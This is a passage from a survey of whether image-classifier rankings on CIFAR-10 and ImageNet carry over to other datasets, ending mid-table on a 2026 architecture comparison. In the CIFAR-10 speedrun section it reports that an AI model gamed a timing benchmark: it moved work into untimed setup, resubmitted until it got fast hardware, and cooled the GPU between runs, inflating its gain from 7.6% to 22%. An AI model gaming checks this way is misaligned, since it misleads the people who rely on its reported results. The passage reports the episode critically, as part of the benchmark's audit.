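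The result has two limitations for CIFAR-10. All 16 networks had become known for their ImageNet scores, so the sample leaves out any architecture specialized to CIFAR-10, meaning one that did well there and failed on ImageNet. The networks' ImageNet accuracies also ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%, and even with a high correlation across those nine or so percentage points, many networks with similar ImageNet accuracies could rank in the opposite order on CIFAR-10.

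### ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt tested whether the ranking of architectures on ImageNet depends on features peculiar to ImageNet. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures per class, but otherwise made it as different as they could. They excluded ImageNet's classes and took the pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. A language model chose each picture by comparing its caption with the dictionary definition of the class, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to identify which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

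Nine architectures trained from scratch on ImageNot ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. They ranged from AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the wave of deep learning on ImageNet, to the Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network of 2022. Accuracy was far lower on ImageNot, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative gains were nearly equal. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. The architectures' relative accuracies on the two datasets fit a straight line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

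An experimenter who knows the expected ranking can reproduce it unintentionally by tuning any network that ranks lower than expected until it scores better. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt gave every architecture the same number of training attempts and widened the range of settings only if a network failed to train at all. But they started from the settings each architecture had used on ImageNet, which differed. ConvNeXt, for example, trained on blends of several images, while AlexNet and ResNet did not. The matching rankings are therefore evidence about architectures together with their training recipes, and some of the newer networks' advantage may come from newer recipes.

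In ImageNot, a study of ImageNet's ranking, Salaudeen and Hardt also trained the nine architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10. They drew 24 combinations of settings for each architecture from the same ranges, which made the training recipes more nearly equal, and repeated the training three times. Average accuracy ranged from 89% for AlexNet to 95% for ConvNeXt. The ranking differed from ImageNet's only where the networks' error bars overlapped.

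Ten years of architectures span 28 points on ImageNet but only six on CIFAR-10. Results on the two datasets separate the designs into the same generations. However, the results for most of the best networks overlapped, and three runs per architecture were too few to show whether the two datasets also rank those networks in the same order.

### Why a ranking can carry over when scores do not

An architecture's accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. The best cells in NAS-Bench-201 reach 94% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on ImageNet16-120. Accuracy can change even when one dataset closely imitates another. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* describes an attempt to recreate ImageNet from web pictures chosen by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the recreated version. Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to people selecting ImageNet's pictures by eye, which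 favoured typical and simple examples of each class.

The ranking of architectures can stay the same from one dataset to another even when their accuracies change. Suppose each architecture has a single skill s, and its accuracy on dataset d is f_d(s), where f_d increases with s. Any two datasets then give the same ranking, even if their functions differ and produce different scores. Wrong labels, blurred pictures or more classes can lower every score without changing the order. This argument fails if architectures have different skills for different kinds of images, so experiments are needed to determine whether a ranking carries over.

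Freiesleben and Zezulka argue in their analysis of ImageNet that rankings carry over to other datasets better than scores do. They borrow from the theory of psychological testing, where a test result supports a conclusion only under stated conditions, and distinguish three steps. The first goes from the test images to new images of the same kind, the second to other datasets, and the third to image classification in general. They consider the second step poorly supported for scores, which often drop sharply after small changes to the data, but well supported for rankings. They therefore recommend limiting conclusions to rankings.

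They cite Kornblith and colleagues for "near-perfect rank preservation" between ImageNet and other datasets, but this evidence is weaker than they present it because it comes from networks pretrained on ImageNet. For architectures trained from scratch, Spearman's rho was 0.59. ImageNot supports their conclusion better because its networks were trained without ImageNet images.

Their argument also concerns only ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and much larger images. Evidence for the same conclusion about CIFAR-10 has to come from experiments that include it, chiefly NAS-Bench-201 and the from-scratch comparisons by Kornblith and colleagues and by Salaudeen and Hardt. These experiments support using CIFAR-10 to tell good architectures from mediocre ones for other photographs of objects, provided the architectures are trained with the same recipe. They give little support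 for ranking architectures that differ by a few tenths of a point in single runs.

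## Studies in which the rankings do not carry over, and why the results differ (2021–2026)

In 2021 a Swiss group compared 500 networks that all needed about the same amount of computing, and found almost no relation between their order on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. Other groups have since reported weak agreement on satellite pictures, medical images and non-photographic data. These results conflict less with the favourable ones than they seem to, because a rank correlation depends on which architectures are compared as well as on the datasets. Most of the favourable comparisons included some networks that were much better than others.

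### 500 networks of equal cost

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, drew networks at random from a family of designs called AnyNetX. Each network has a fixed first layer, four stages of residual blocks and a final classifier. Four numbers describe each stage: the number of blocks (up to 16), their width (up to 1,024 filters), how far each block narrows in the middle, and how its filters divide into parallel groups. The researchers kept drawing until they had 500 networks that each used about 360 to 400 million operations per image, roughly a thirtieth of what a 152-layer ResNet uses.

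They trained all 500 networks from scratch on nine datasets, using a deliberately plain recipe with flipped and cropped images and a standard optimizer. Training lasted 10 epochs on ImageNet and 20 or 30 on the other datasets. They then computed Spearman's rho between the networks' errors on ImageNet and on each of the other datasets. The last column of the table gives the same correlation using a version of ImageNet cut down to about as many classes as the other dataset has.

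| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Rho with ImageNet | Rho with cut-down ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | museum specimens of beetles | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 | skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 | coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects and animals | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete | concrete with and without cracks | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicles and animals | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
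| Natural | types of scenery | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Powerline | landscapes with and without power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The zero for Concrete is a ceiling effect, since nearly every network solved that task. A ceiling effect does not explain the low correlation for CIFAR-10. A rho of −0.10 means that the order on ImageNet accounts for about 1% of the variation in the order on CIFAR-10, and some of the best networks on ImageNet did very badly on CIFAR-10. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that for CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline, choosing an architecture by its ImageNet score is worse than choosing at random. That is fair for Natural and Powerline, but the correlation for CIFAR-10 is so close to zero that "no better than random" would be safer.

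The table also supports the use of small photographs as a test, since CIFAR-100 had a correlation of 0.69 with both the skin lesions and the coral reefs, higher than ImageNet had with either. Unusual subject matter alone is evidently not enough to disrupt a ranking.

### Class count, depth and width

To find out why the datasets differed, Tuggener and colleagues removed classes from ImageNet at random and changed nothing else. With 100 of the 1,000 classes, the 500 networks kept almost the same order. With ten classes the agreement was much weaker, and with two it had almost disappeared. Matching the number of classes raised CIFAR-10's correlation with ImageNet from −0.10 to 0.45, and the average over all eight datasets from 0.19 to 0.51.

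Removing classes also removes images, which might have been the real cause. To check, the researchers made another version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each, about as many images in total as the ten-class version. Its ranking agreed with CIFAR-10's only slightly better than the full ImageNet ranking did, so the number of classes mattered more than the number of images. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 leaves about four fifths of the variation in rank unexplained.

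The number of classes changed which network shape did best. The next table shows how a network's error correlates with its depth (total number of blocks) and with the total width of its stages. A positive value means that deeper or wider networks tended to make more errors.

| Classes kept from ImageNet | Correlation of error with depth | Correlation of error with width |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.21 | −0.51 |
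| 100 | −0.02 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.18 |

Deeper networks did slightly better with 1,000 classes but slightly worse with ten. Wider networks did better throughout, though by less when there were few classes. Since all the networks needed about the same amount of computation to run, a designer who adds blocks has to make them narrower, which reduces any benefit from the added depth.

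The network widths that worked well on both CIFAR datasets were similar to those that worked well on ImageNet, but the depths were different. The best networks on CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten blocks in total, while the best on ImageNet had at least ten. The deeper networks made more errors than the shallower ones even on CIFAR-100's training images, so overfitting does not explain the difference. A training recipe better suited to deep networks might therefore have changed the ranking.

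### Short training and a first layer for large pictures

The networks in this study were poor by CIFAR-10 standards, with errors from about 18% to 40%, while reference networks from the same software had errors of 5% to 6%. Two features of the experiment could explain the high errors. Thirty epochs is a short training run for CIFAR-10, and the first layer was built for large photographs. Such a layer shrinks the image grid immediately, and three of the four stages shrink it again, so little of a 32-pixel picture is left for the later blocks to process.

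Tuggener and colleagues retrained all 500 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and, in a separate experiment, gave them a first layer that shrinks the image less and has no pooling. Each change brought the best network's error below 10%, but the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results fell slightly. The correlation with ten-class ImageNet remained much higher in both cases. They also tracked 20 of the networks through 200 epochs, and the order barely changed after the first 30.

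Seed variation does not explain the difference either. The researchers trained two networks, one slightly better than average and one slightly worse, 250 times each on CIFAR-10. The two sets of results hardly overlapped, and each varied far less than the results across the 500 networks in the study.

The finding is solid for networks trained quickly with a plain recipe, but nobody has shown that it holds when each network is tuned as carefully as a published architecture. All 500 networks had the same hyperparameters, which cannot have suited them equally. The researchers tested longer training and the new first layer only separately, and the best networks were still several points worse than the reference ones. They also lengthened the training on CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline but not on ImageNet, where training lasted only ten epochs and so put networks that learn slowly at a disadvantage.

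### The same cells on muscle signals and fluid flow

NAS-Bench-201, with its 15,625 small cells, had given some of the best evidence that rankings carry over. But its datasets contained only small photographs, and *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* advises against relying on it alone to show that a search method works on different data. For *NAS-Bench-360*, Renbo Tu, Nicholas Roberts and colleagues retrained all the cells on two tasks of another kind. In NinaPro, a network recognises 18 hand gestures from the electrical muscle signals that armbands record. In Darcy Flow, it predicts the later state of a fluid from its initial state.

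The rankings of these cells on the two new tasks were "uncorrelated" with their ranking on CIFAR-100, which agrees closely with their ranking on CIFAR-10. This is more striking than a low correlation among only good cells would be, because the candidates included many bad cells, which normally raise a correlation.

Part of the difference may still be noise. Tu and colleagues trained each cell only once on the new tasks, and on NinaPro the good cells were practically tied. Five search methods that trained their candidates separately found cells with average errors between 8.07% and 8.17%, while individual searches by the same method varied by 0.6 to 0.9 points. When thousands of cells are nearly tied, noise changes their order and lowers the correlation between two tasks, even if the same designs work best on both. The very worst designs also stayed bad. On both NinaPro and photographs, DARTS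 chose a cell that only copies its input, and that cell's error on NinaPro was 22%.

Noise cannot fully explain why the rankings differ, though. Tu and colleagues also estimated how much each operation in a cell contributes to accuracy. These contributions were nearly the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the shrunken ImageNet pictures. They were very different on the muscle signals and the fluid task, which also differed from each other.

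Changing the geometry of the images can also have a large effect. One of the benchmark's ten tasks projects CIFAR-100's images onto half a sphere and rotates them at random. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 images, a Wide ResNet and networks found by GAEA, a later version of DARTS, had nearly equal errors of 23.4% and 24.0%. On the projected images, the Wide ResNet's error was 85.8% and GAEA's was 48.2%. On the muscle signals, the Wide ResNet did much better, with an error of 6.8% against GAEA's 17.7%. GAEA searched for a new network on each task, so these results compare two ways to get a network, not two fixed architectures.

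### Datasets kept secret from the designers

A researcher who knows the test datasets can adjust a method to them without meaning to. Geada, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets*, describe eight datasets that they made for a series of competitions. Contestants submitted search programs, which the organisers ran on data the contestants had never seen. Four of the eight were:

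- AddNIST, in which three handwritten digits lie on top of each other in red, green and blue, and the label depends on their sum;
- Language, in which dots on a grid spell out four words, and the network has to name the language;
- CIFARTile, in which four CIFAR-10 images form a square, and the label depends on how many different classes they show;
- GeoClassing, in which the network has to tell from a satellite picture which of ten countries it shows.

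For comparison, Geada and colleagues trained seven well-known architectures on every dataset. These are their accuracies on the four:

| Architecture | AddNIST | Language | CIFARTile | GeoClassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 93.5% | 84.6% | 51.3% | 94.2% |
| AlexNet | 94.9% | 85.7% | 48.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNeXt | 91.4% | 94.0% | 46.2% | 90.0% |
| MNASNet | 90.5% | 84.6% | 48.5% | 86.0% |
| VGG, 16 layers | 92.1% | 84.5% | 24.4% | 83.7% |
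| ResNet, 18 layers | 92.1% | 87.0% | 45.6% | 80.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 38.1% | 83.4% | 31.1% | 72.8% |
| Random guessing | 5% | 10% | 25% | 10% |

Of the eight datasets, DenseNet came first on four, AlexNet on three and ResNeXt on one. ConvNeXt came last on seven. By contrast, when Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, AlexNet, the oldest design, came last and ConvNeXt, the newest, came first.

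Much of that reversal probably comes from the training recipe. Salaudeen and Hardt tuned each architecture, while Geada and colleagues trained all of them with the same learning rate for 64 epochs and acknowledge that tuning might have helped ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's 38% accuracy on a task where every other network exceeds 90% suggests that its training went wrong. The changes in rank among the other six networks are harder to dismiss as a training problem. ResNeXt, for example, came first on Language by seven points but fifth of the seven on AddNIST.

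CIFARTile is the most instructive of the eight for CIFAR-10 because it uses the same photographs for a different task. None of the seven well-known architectures scored much above 50%. The search method PC-DARTS found a network that scored 92.3%, and even random search among DARTS designs reached 90.7%. On CIFAR-10, the published scores of DenseNet and the DARTS designs differ by about a point. Geada and colleagues do not explain the 40-point gap on CIFARTile. One possible cause is a first layer that shrinks small pictures too quickly, a weakness that Tuggener and colleagues had to rule out in their own study.

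The ranking of the search methods also varied by dataset. PC-DARTS did best of the three methods on four datasets, and the other two did best on two each. On three datasets, random search in the DARTS space beat both methods that used that space. The competition entries had only 24 hours for three datasets, but the best of them beat all the standard networks and the three published methods on three of the eight datasets. On GeoClassing, however, the winning margin was about four of the 8,751 test images.

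### Satellite, medical and wildlife pictures

Simon Kornblith's earlier study had favoured ImageNet as a guide to other datasets, but a later one he co-wrote, *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023), was less favourable. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt point out that all 12 datasets in the earlier study consisted of pictures from the web. They chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose, and tested 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet and carefully tuned on each dataset. The correlations below are for the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

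| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detecting melanoma in pictures of skin | 0.44 |
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.26 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.12 |
| Grading eye disease from pictures of the retina | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use in satellite pictures | 0.05 |

With at most 19 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significantly different from zero, so these figures cannot distinguish a weak relation from none. The satellite task was also nearly saturated, with most networks scoring above 99%. The retina task was not, since more data augmentation, larger images and extra training data raised the score considerably, although newer architectures did not.

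Fang and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the source of the pictures. They reject the number of classes as an explanation because CIFAR-10 has only ten, yet they found a strong correlation between its results and ImageNet's. This seems to directly contradict Tuggener and colleagues. The choice of networks is a more likely reason for the difference than pretraining. Only Fang and colleagues relied on pretraining, but when Tuggener and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, the correlation for CIFAR-10 did not change much. Fang and colleagues used networks that differed greatly in size and ranged from AlexNet to recent designs, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, while the networks Tuggener and colleagues used all required the same amount of computation.

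Stevens (2025) found a similar result with wildlife pictures. *BioBench* compared 46 pretrained models on ImageNet and on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton, fungi and individual beluga whales. Spearman's rho was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens takes the drop as a sign that ImageNet stops being a useful guide once models are good, but keeping only the top scorers lowers a correlation by itself. Cutting the spread of ImageNet scores by 30% would be enough to lower 0.55 to 0.42, and the selection probably cut it further, because several of the discarded models scored below 50%.

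BioBench is also weak evidence about architecture. The models it compares were trained on different images, and Stevens kept their features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. CLIP and BioCLIP 2 have the same architecture, a large Vision Transformer, but their order reverses between ImageNet and the ecology tasks. CLIP scored higher on ImageNet (83.9% to 80.0%), while BioCLIP 2, which was trained on images of living things, scored higher on the ecology tasks (41.7 points to 36.7).

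*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026), which covers chest X-rays, withdraws an earlier statement that the choice of architecture never makes much difference. In one test the convolutional networks scored about the same, a small Vision Transformer scored lower, and training was unstable for Swin, another transformer. None of these studies of specialist images compares its ranking with one from CIFAR-10. They show that ImageNet can be a poor guide to such images, and there is no obvious reason to expect CIFAR-10, with its smaller pictures and fewer classes, to be a better one.

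### How the choice of candidates changes the correlation

Suppose six architectures rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 on one dataset and 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 on another. The squared differences in rank add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and Spearman's rho is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83, which most researchers would call strong agreement. Among the top three alone, the squared differences still add up to 6, but rho is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. A researcher can therefore use the first dataset to rule out the three worst architectures, but the architecture it ranks first is only third on the second dataset.

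The same pattern occurs when researchers estimate accuracy quickly instead of training each design fully. In *Boosting Order-Preserving and Transferability for Neural Architecture Search*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated accuracies with one large network whose weights all the candidates share. The estimates separated good designs from random ones well. But when the researchers separately trained the ten designs with the highest estimates, Kendall's tau between the estimated and trained rankings was only 0.17, which is no better than chance for ten designs. Both rankings came from the same dataset, so this result doesn't show whether rankings carry over to new kinds of images. It does show that an imperfect measure can sort a wide range of designs but fail to rank the best ones, as happened when Dong and Yang compared only the best cells of NAS-Bench-201 across datasets.

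Differences in network size can, almost on their own, make rankings agree across datasets. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined methods for predicting which pretrained network will do best on a new dataset. Researchers usually test these methods on 11 networks, mostly ResNets and DenseNets of various sizes, and on datasets that include CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues ranked the networks in the same order for every dataset, based mainly on size. On a version of Kendall's tau that gives extra weight to the top places, this fixed order averaged 0.91 over six datasets, and the best prediction method averaged 0.57.

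Singh and colleagues chose the fixed order already knowing which networks usually won. It still shows that one order fits CIFAR-10, aircraft, pets, food and textures almost equally well when a 152-layer ResNet is compared with networks designed for phones. When they removed the largest networks until one of each family was left, most of the prediction methods' scores dropped sharply. They recommend comparing architectures with similar computing budgets, as Tuggener and colleagues had done.

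A little algebra shows why this matters so much. Let an architecture's score on one dataset be g + a and its score on another be g + b. Here g is a general quality that counts on both, and a and b are independent amounts, specific to each dataset, that also include luck. If g has variance G, and a and b each have variance S, then

correlation = G / (G + S)

If an architecture's accuracy on each of two datasets is the sum of its general quality and an independent part specific to that dataset, the correlation between the two accuracies depends on how much the architectures differ in general quality. When general quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and each specific part has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 9/10 = 0.9. On the same datasets, it falls to 0.5 among architectures whose general quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and to 0.2 when that standard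 deviation is half a point.

This formula cannot give a negative value. For that, some property has to help on one dataset and hurt on the other, as depth did in the study of 500 networks. If the property shifts scores with variance D, upward on one dataset and downward on the other, then

correlation = (G − D) / (G + D + S)

With S = 1 and D = 2, the correlation is 0.58 when G is 9 and −0.25 when G is 1. Requiring all networks to use the same amount of compute removes differences in size, which is probably a large part of general quality, so the ranking depends on depth and width. NAS-Bench-201 instead fixes depth and width and includes cells that hardly work. Both studies can therefore be right about CIFAR-10.

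Agreement between rankings depends on how much of the spread in accuracy comes from qualities that matter on both datasets. A wide spread alone does not guarantee it. The 500 networks differed by many points on CIFAR-10, and the cells in NAS-Bench-360 ranged from good to useless. Correlations between other properties also depend on which models are compared. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that among convolutional networks, but only weakly among transformers, accuracy correlates closely with "shape bias", the tendency to recognise objects by outline instead of texture.

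Some researchers now deliberately leave out weak architectures. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from body sensors, compares only the 17 architectures that came within five points of the best on at least one of its 29 datasets. When it ranks them by average score on two separate groups of five datasets, about one pair of architectures in four changes order between the rankings. With 14 datasets in each group, about one pair in six does. Although the data are not images, the results suggest that a ranking of strong architectures on a single dataset is weak evidence of how they would rank on others.

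### Specialization to CIFAR-10

The 500 random networks show how an architecture can become specialized to CIFAR-10 without any misuse of the test set. A researcher choosing among them by CIFAR-10 score would tend to pick a shallow network, because shallow networks really are better at CIFAR-10 for the same amount of compute. That network would also do well on CIFAR-10.1, whose images come from the same source, but it could easily be mediocre on ImageNet.

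Some design choices carry over to new datasets better than others. The choice of operations carried over well between the photograph datasets in NAS-Bench-201, but poorly to muscle signals and fluid flow. Choices of depth and width did not carry over reliably even between photograph datasets.

Search methods can also be specialized to CIFAR-10. Geada and colleagues argue that years of experiments have shown which designs do well on CIFAR-10, so developers of a search program may unknowingly build one that favors those designs. The best method varied across their eight datasets, which is consistent with this argument but does not prove it, since methods can also perform differently across tasks for other reasons. CNAS is a clearer case, because it beat random designs only on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

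There is some evidence that testing on several dissimilar datasets helps protect against rankings that do not carry over. Fang and colleagues found that, for four of their six practical tasks, a network's average score on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did, even though those five included subjects as different as retinas, leaves and land seen from space.

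## What CIFAR-10 is used for after saturation (2017–2026)

By late 2020 the best model misclassified only 30 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, too few for accuracy to separate the leaders. Many researchers now use the dataset to measure how fast a network can learn it, or how well a network classifies corrupted copies of its images. Others still compare architectures on it, often at accuracies far below the record.

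### The race to 94%

In the CIFAR-10 track of DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University ran from 2017 to 2020, entrants competed to train a network to 94% test accuracy in the least time or at the lowest cost. The fastest early entry on a single graphics card took 341 seconds, according to Cambridge Network's *sets new deep learning standard*. That entry, by a student named Ben Johnson, used a smaller network and did part of the arithmetic at lower precision.

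David Page then entered ResNet-9, a nine-layer residual network. Lambda's *ResNet9* reports Page's calculation that a program which used the hardware perfectly would finish in 40 seconds on an Nvidia V100 card. A 2019 version took 26 seconds, so Page must also have reduced the computation needed. The last DAWNBench winner, a modified copy of Page's program, took 10 seconds but used eight cards.

Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, kept the 94% target and set rules for timing and accuracy. Timing starts when the program first reads the training images and stops when it has labelled the test images. Accuracy must average at least 94% over repeated runs, and Jordan's average comes from 1,000 runs. Averaging prevents a single run with a lucky random seed from setting a record, which was possible in the accuracy tables.

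AI agents have since begun competing for the record. Hiverge, which METR (2026) describes as an agent system built for machine-learning research, held it at 1.98 seconds when Fulcrum, a group building a benchmark of AI research ability, gave Hiverge's program to three language models. Each model had five attempts to make the program faster. Fulcrum (2026) reports in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded. Its best version averaged 1.828 seconds over 200 runs.

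| Program | Seconds on one A100 card |
|---|---|
| Last DAWNBench winner | about 32 |
| Page, 2019 | about 10.4 |
| tysam-code, 2023 | 6.3 |
| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 |
| Jordan, with the Muon optimizer | 2.59 |
| Hiverge | 1.98 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.83 |

Fable's main idea was to start training on images shrunk to 24×24 pixels, move to 28×28 after a few epochs, and finish at full size. The early steps take much less compute, which saves more than the slightly longer schedule adds. Competitors in ImageNet speed contests had done this for years, but nobody had published it for CIFAR-10.

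Fable also cheated on the timing. It moved work into the untimed set-up, resubmitted its program until it ran on a fast machine, and let the GPU cool for 60 seconds before each run. Its improvement was 22% on the timer used during the attempts. After an audit removed these tricks, the best run's improvement was 7.6%.

Even an honest lead of that size could come partly from tuning on the test images, which competitors do. In Jordan's experiments, a change that raised accuracy by 0.07 points at this level saved about 5% of the training. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, tuning on test images gained 0.08 to 0.18 points, which at the same rate would save very roughly 6% to 14%. Every competitor has this advantage, but not necessarily to the same degree.

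### Where the time went

Jordan added one change at a time to a plain network with seven convolutional layers and just under 2 million weights:

| Change | Epochs to reach 94% | Seconds on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 18.3 |
| Whitening first layer | 21 | 8.0 |
| Later layers start by copying their input | 18 | 6.8 |
| Learning rate 64 times higher for some weights | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Lookahead, which steadies the weights by averaging | 12 | 4.6 |
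| Predictions averaged over six views of each test image | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating flip | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compiling the program in advance | 9.9 | 3.29 |

The first change saved the most. It initializes the first layer's filters to remove correlations between neighbouring pixels, much as Coates and colleagues did with their image patches in 2011, and keeps the filters fixed during training.

Jordan invented alternating flip. Programs usually mirror each training image at random, so half of the images appear in the same orientation in any two consecutive epochs. Jordan's program instead mirrors each image every second epoch, so the network sees both versions of every image in each pair of epochs.

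These steps affect the training recipe and the way the program runs, without adding layers or changing how the layers connect. Together they made training more than five times as fast. Jordan also compares the result with the best system of 2011, which reached 80.5% accuracy with 26 times as much computation.

A recipe tuned this hard for one dataset might fail on others, so Jordan tested a larger version of the program, built to reach 96% on CIFAR-10, on three more datasets. The settings stayed the same, except that mirroring was turned off for house numbers. The program reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.5% for ordinary ResNet-18 training, and was slightly ahead on the house numbers and on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10's images with shrunken ones from ImageNet. The recipe clearly works beyond CIFAR-10, but Jordan does not present it as better than ResNet-18 training, because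 the ResNet-18 scores came from other papers and were obtained without averaging over several views of each test image.

### Muon

The drop from 3.29 to 2.59 seconds came with a new optimizer, Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on a batch of images into changes to the weights. *Muon optimizer* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) recommends Muon for the inner layers of a network, which in a convolutional network means all the filters. An older optimizer, AdamW, updates the remaining weights.

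An ordinary optimizer follows the gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest. For a layer whose weights form a matrix, the gradient is also a matrix, G, and like any matrix it can be split into

G = U Σ Vᵀ

Here U and V hold a set of independent directions, and Σ holds the strength of each. A few directions are often much stronger than the rest and dominate the change. As Lingle explains in *AdamW or Muon?*, Muon replaces G with the nearest "semi-orthogonal" matrix, U Vᵀ, which amounts to setting every strength to 1.

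Computing the split exactly at every step would be slow. Muon approximates it with a few rounds of a method called Newton–Schulz, which needs only matrix multiplication, something graphics cards do very quickly. In the simplest version, each round changes a strength s to

1.5s − 0.5s³

A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A strength of 1 stays where it is.

Muon's origin lies partly outside CIFAR-10. The blogger varunneal places its development in the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35 and the CIFAR-10 record by a factor of 1.27. Developers of large Chinese language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, later adopted it.

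The training method Muon helped about as much on small photographs as on text, although the networks have almost no architecture in common. It works in both because it can be applied to any matrix of weights. The layers of a CIFAR-10 network are not as general, and neither are some of the other techniques for speeding up training. For example, a layer that whitens 2×2 patches of pixels has no use in a language model.

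Muon is one success, picked out with hindsight, and the NanoGPT race had tested it on text directly, so it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 results predict what will work in language models. In both races, a new optimizer has to beat one that rivals have already tuned as far as they could. In an ordinary paper, the people who propose an optimizer also tune the old one, and they have little reason to do it well. Jordan was making this point when he said "I only trust speedruns," which varunneal quotes.

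### Damaged images and deliberate attacks

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, fog and other damage added at several strengths. Its companion, CIFAR-10-P, contains sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Both keep the original classes and labels, so they can be used to test any model trained on CIFAR-10.

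A model that is accurate on clean images can still do badly on corrupted ones. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether the usual warning signs of poor generalization work for both. One such sign is sharpness, which is how quickly the training error rises when the weights change slightly. The researchers trained many versions of a small convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet and Network in Network, using different settings. They then compared the ranking of the models by each sign with their ranking by actual drop in accuracy.

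They calculated Kendall's tau separately within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results. This keeps a few very bad networks from producing a high correlation on their own. Measures that worked on clean images did not reliably work on corrupted ones. Sharpness was among the better single measures for choosing a network, but the best choice varied with the architecture.

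The study ranks networks by how much accuracy they lose between the training images and the damaged images, so a less accurate network can rank higher. For example, a network that falls from 80% to 65% loses less than one that falls from 100% to 75%, but it is less accurate on both sets. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main comparison includes only networks that fit the training images almost perfectly, which removes most of the problem. The comparison still does not show which of the three architectures is most accurate on damaged images.

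RobustBench, a public leaderboard, sets a harder test. A program searches for a small change to each image that makes the network give a wrong answer. On the best-known CIFAR-10 list it may change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. If f(x) is the network's answer for image x, the network gets credit only when

f(x + δ) = the correct label, for every allowed change δ

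No program can try every δ, so the score is an upper limit: a better attack could lower it.

This ranking can reverse the ranking by accuracy on clean images. A network with standard training can classify well over 90% of clean images correctly but almost none after the attack. Training on attacked images greatly improves accuracy under attack but usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, so the network that ranks first here may have only mediocre clean accuracy.

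Both tests restore some room for improvement, but they provide little evidence of how specialized models are to the dataset, because their images are altered copies of the same 10,000 test images, with the same ten classes and the same wrong labels.

### A fruit fly's visual system against ResNet-18

Papers that propose a new architecture still report CIFAR-10 scores. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) presents FlyVision, a network modelled on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system. Its first stage has two parallel pathways. One responds to points brighter than their surroundings and outputs max(0, x − s), where x is the brightness at a point and s is the average brightness around it. The other responds to darker points and outputs max(0, s − x). Each of the next three stages processes its own output again before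 passing it on.

They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 from scratch:

| Architecture | Weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11,181,642 | 83.4% |
| FlyVision | 81,408 | 78.0% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s | 62,006 | 70.9% |
| Fully connected network | 402,250 | 52.6% |

FlyVision comes within 5.4 points of ResNet-18, which has 137 times as many weights, but the 83.4% reported for ResNet-18 is very low for that network. Jordan cites 95.6% for ordinary training with no special augmentation. Even ResNet-9, with half as many layers, reached 94.7% in the test-tuning study by Fregonara and colleagues.

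The two 2026 studies trained their networks quite differently:

| | ResNet-18, Li and colleagues | ResNet-9, Fregonara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
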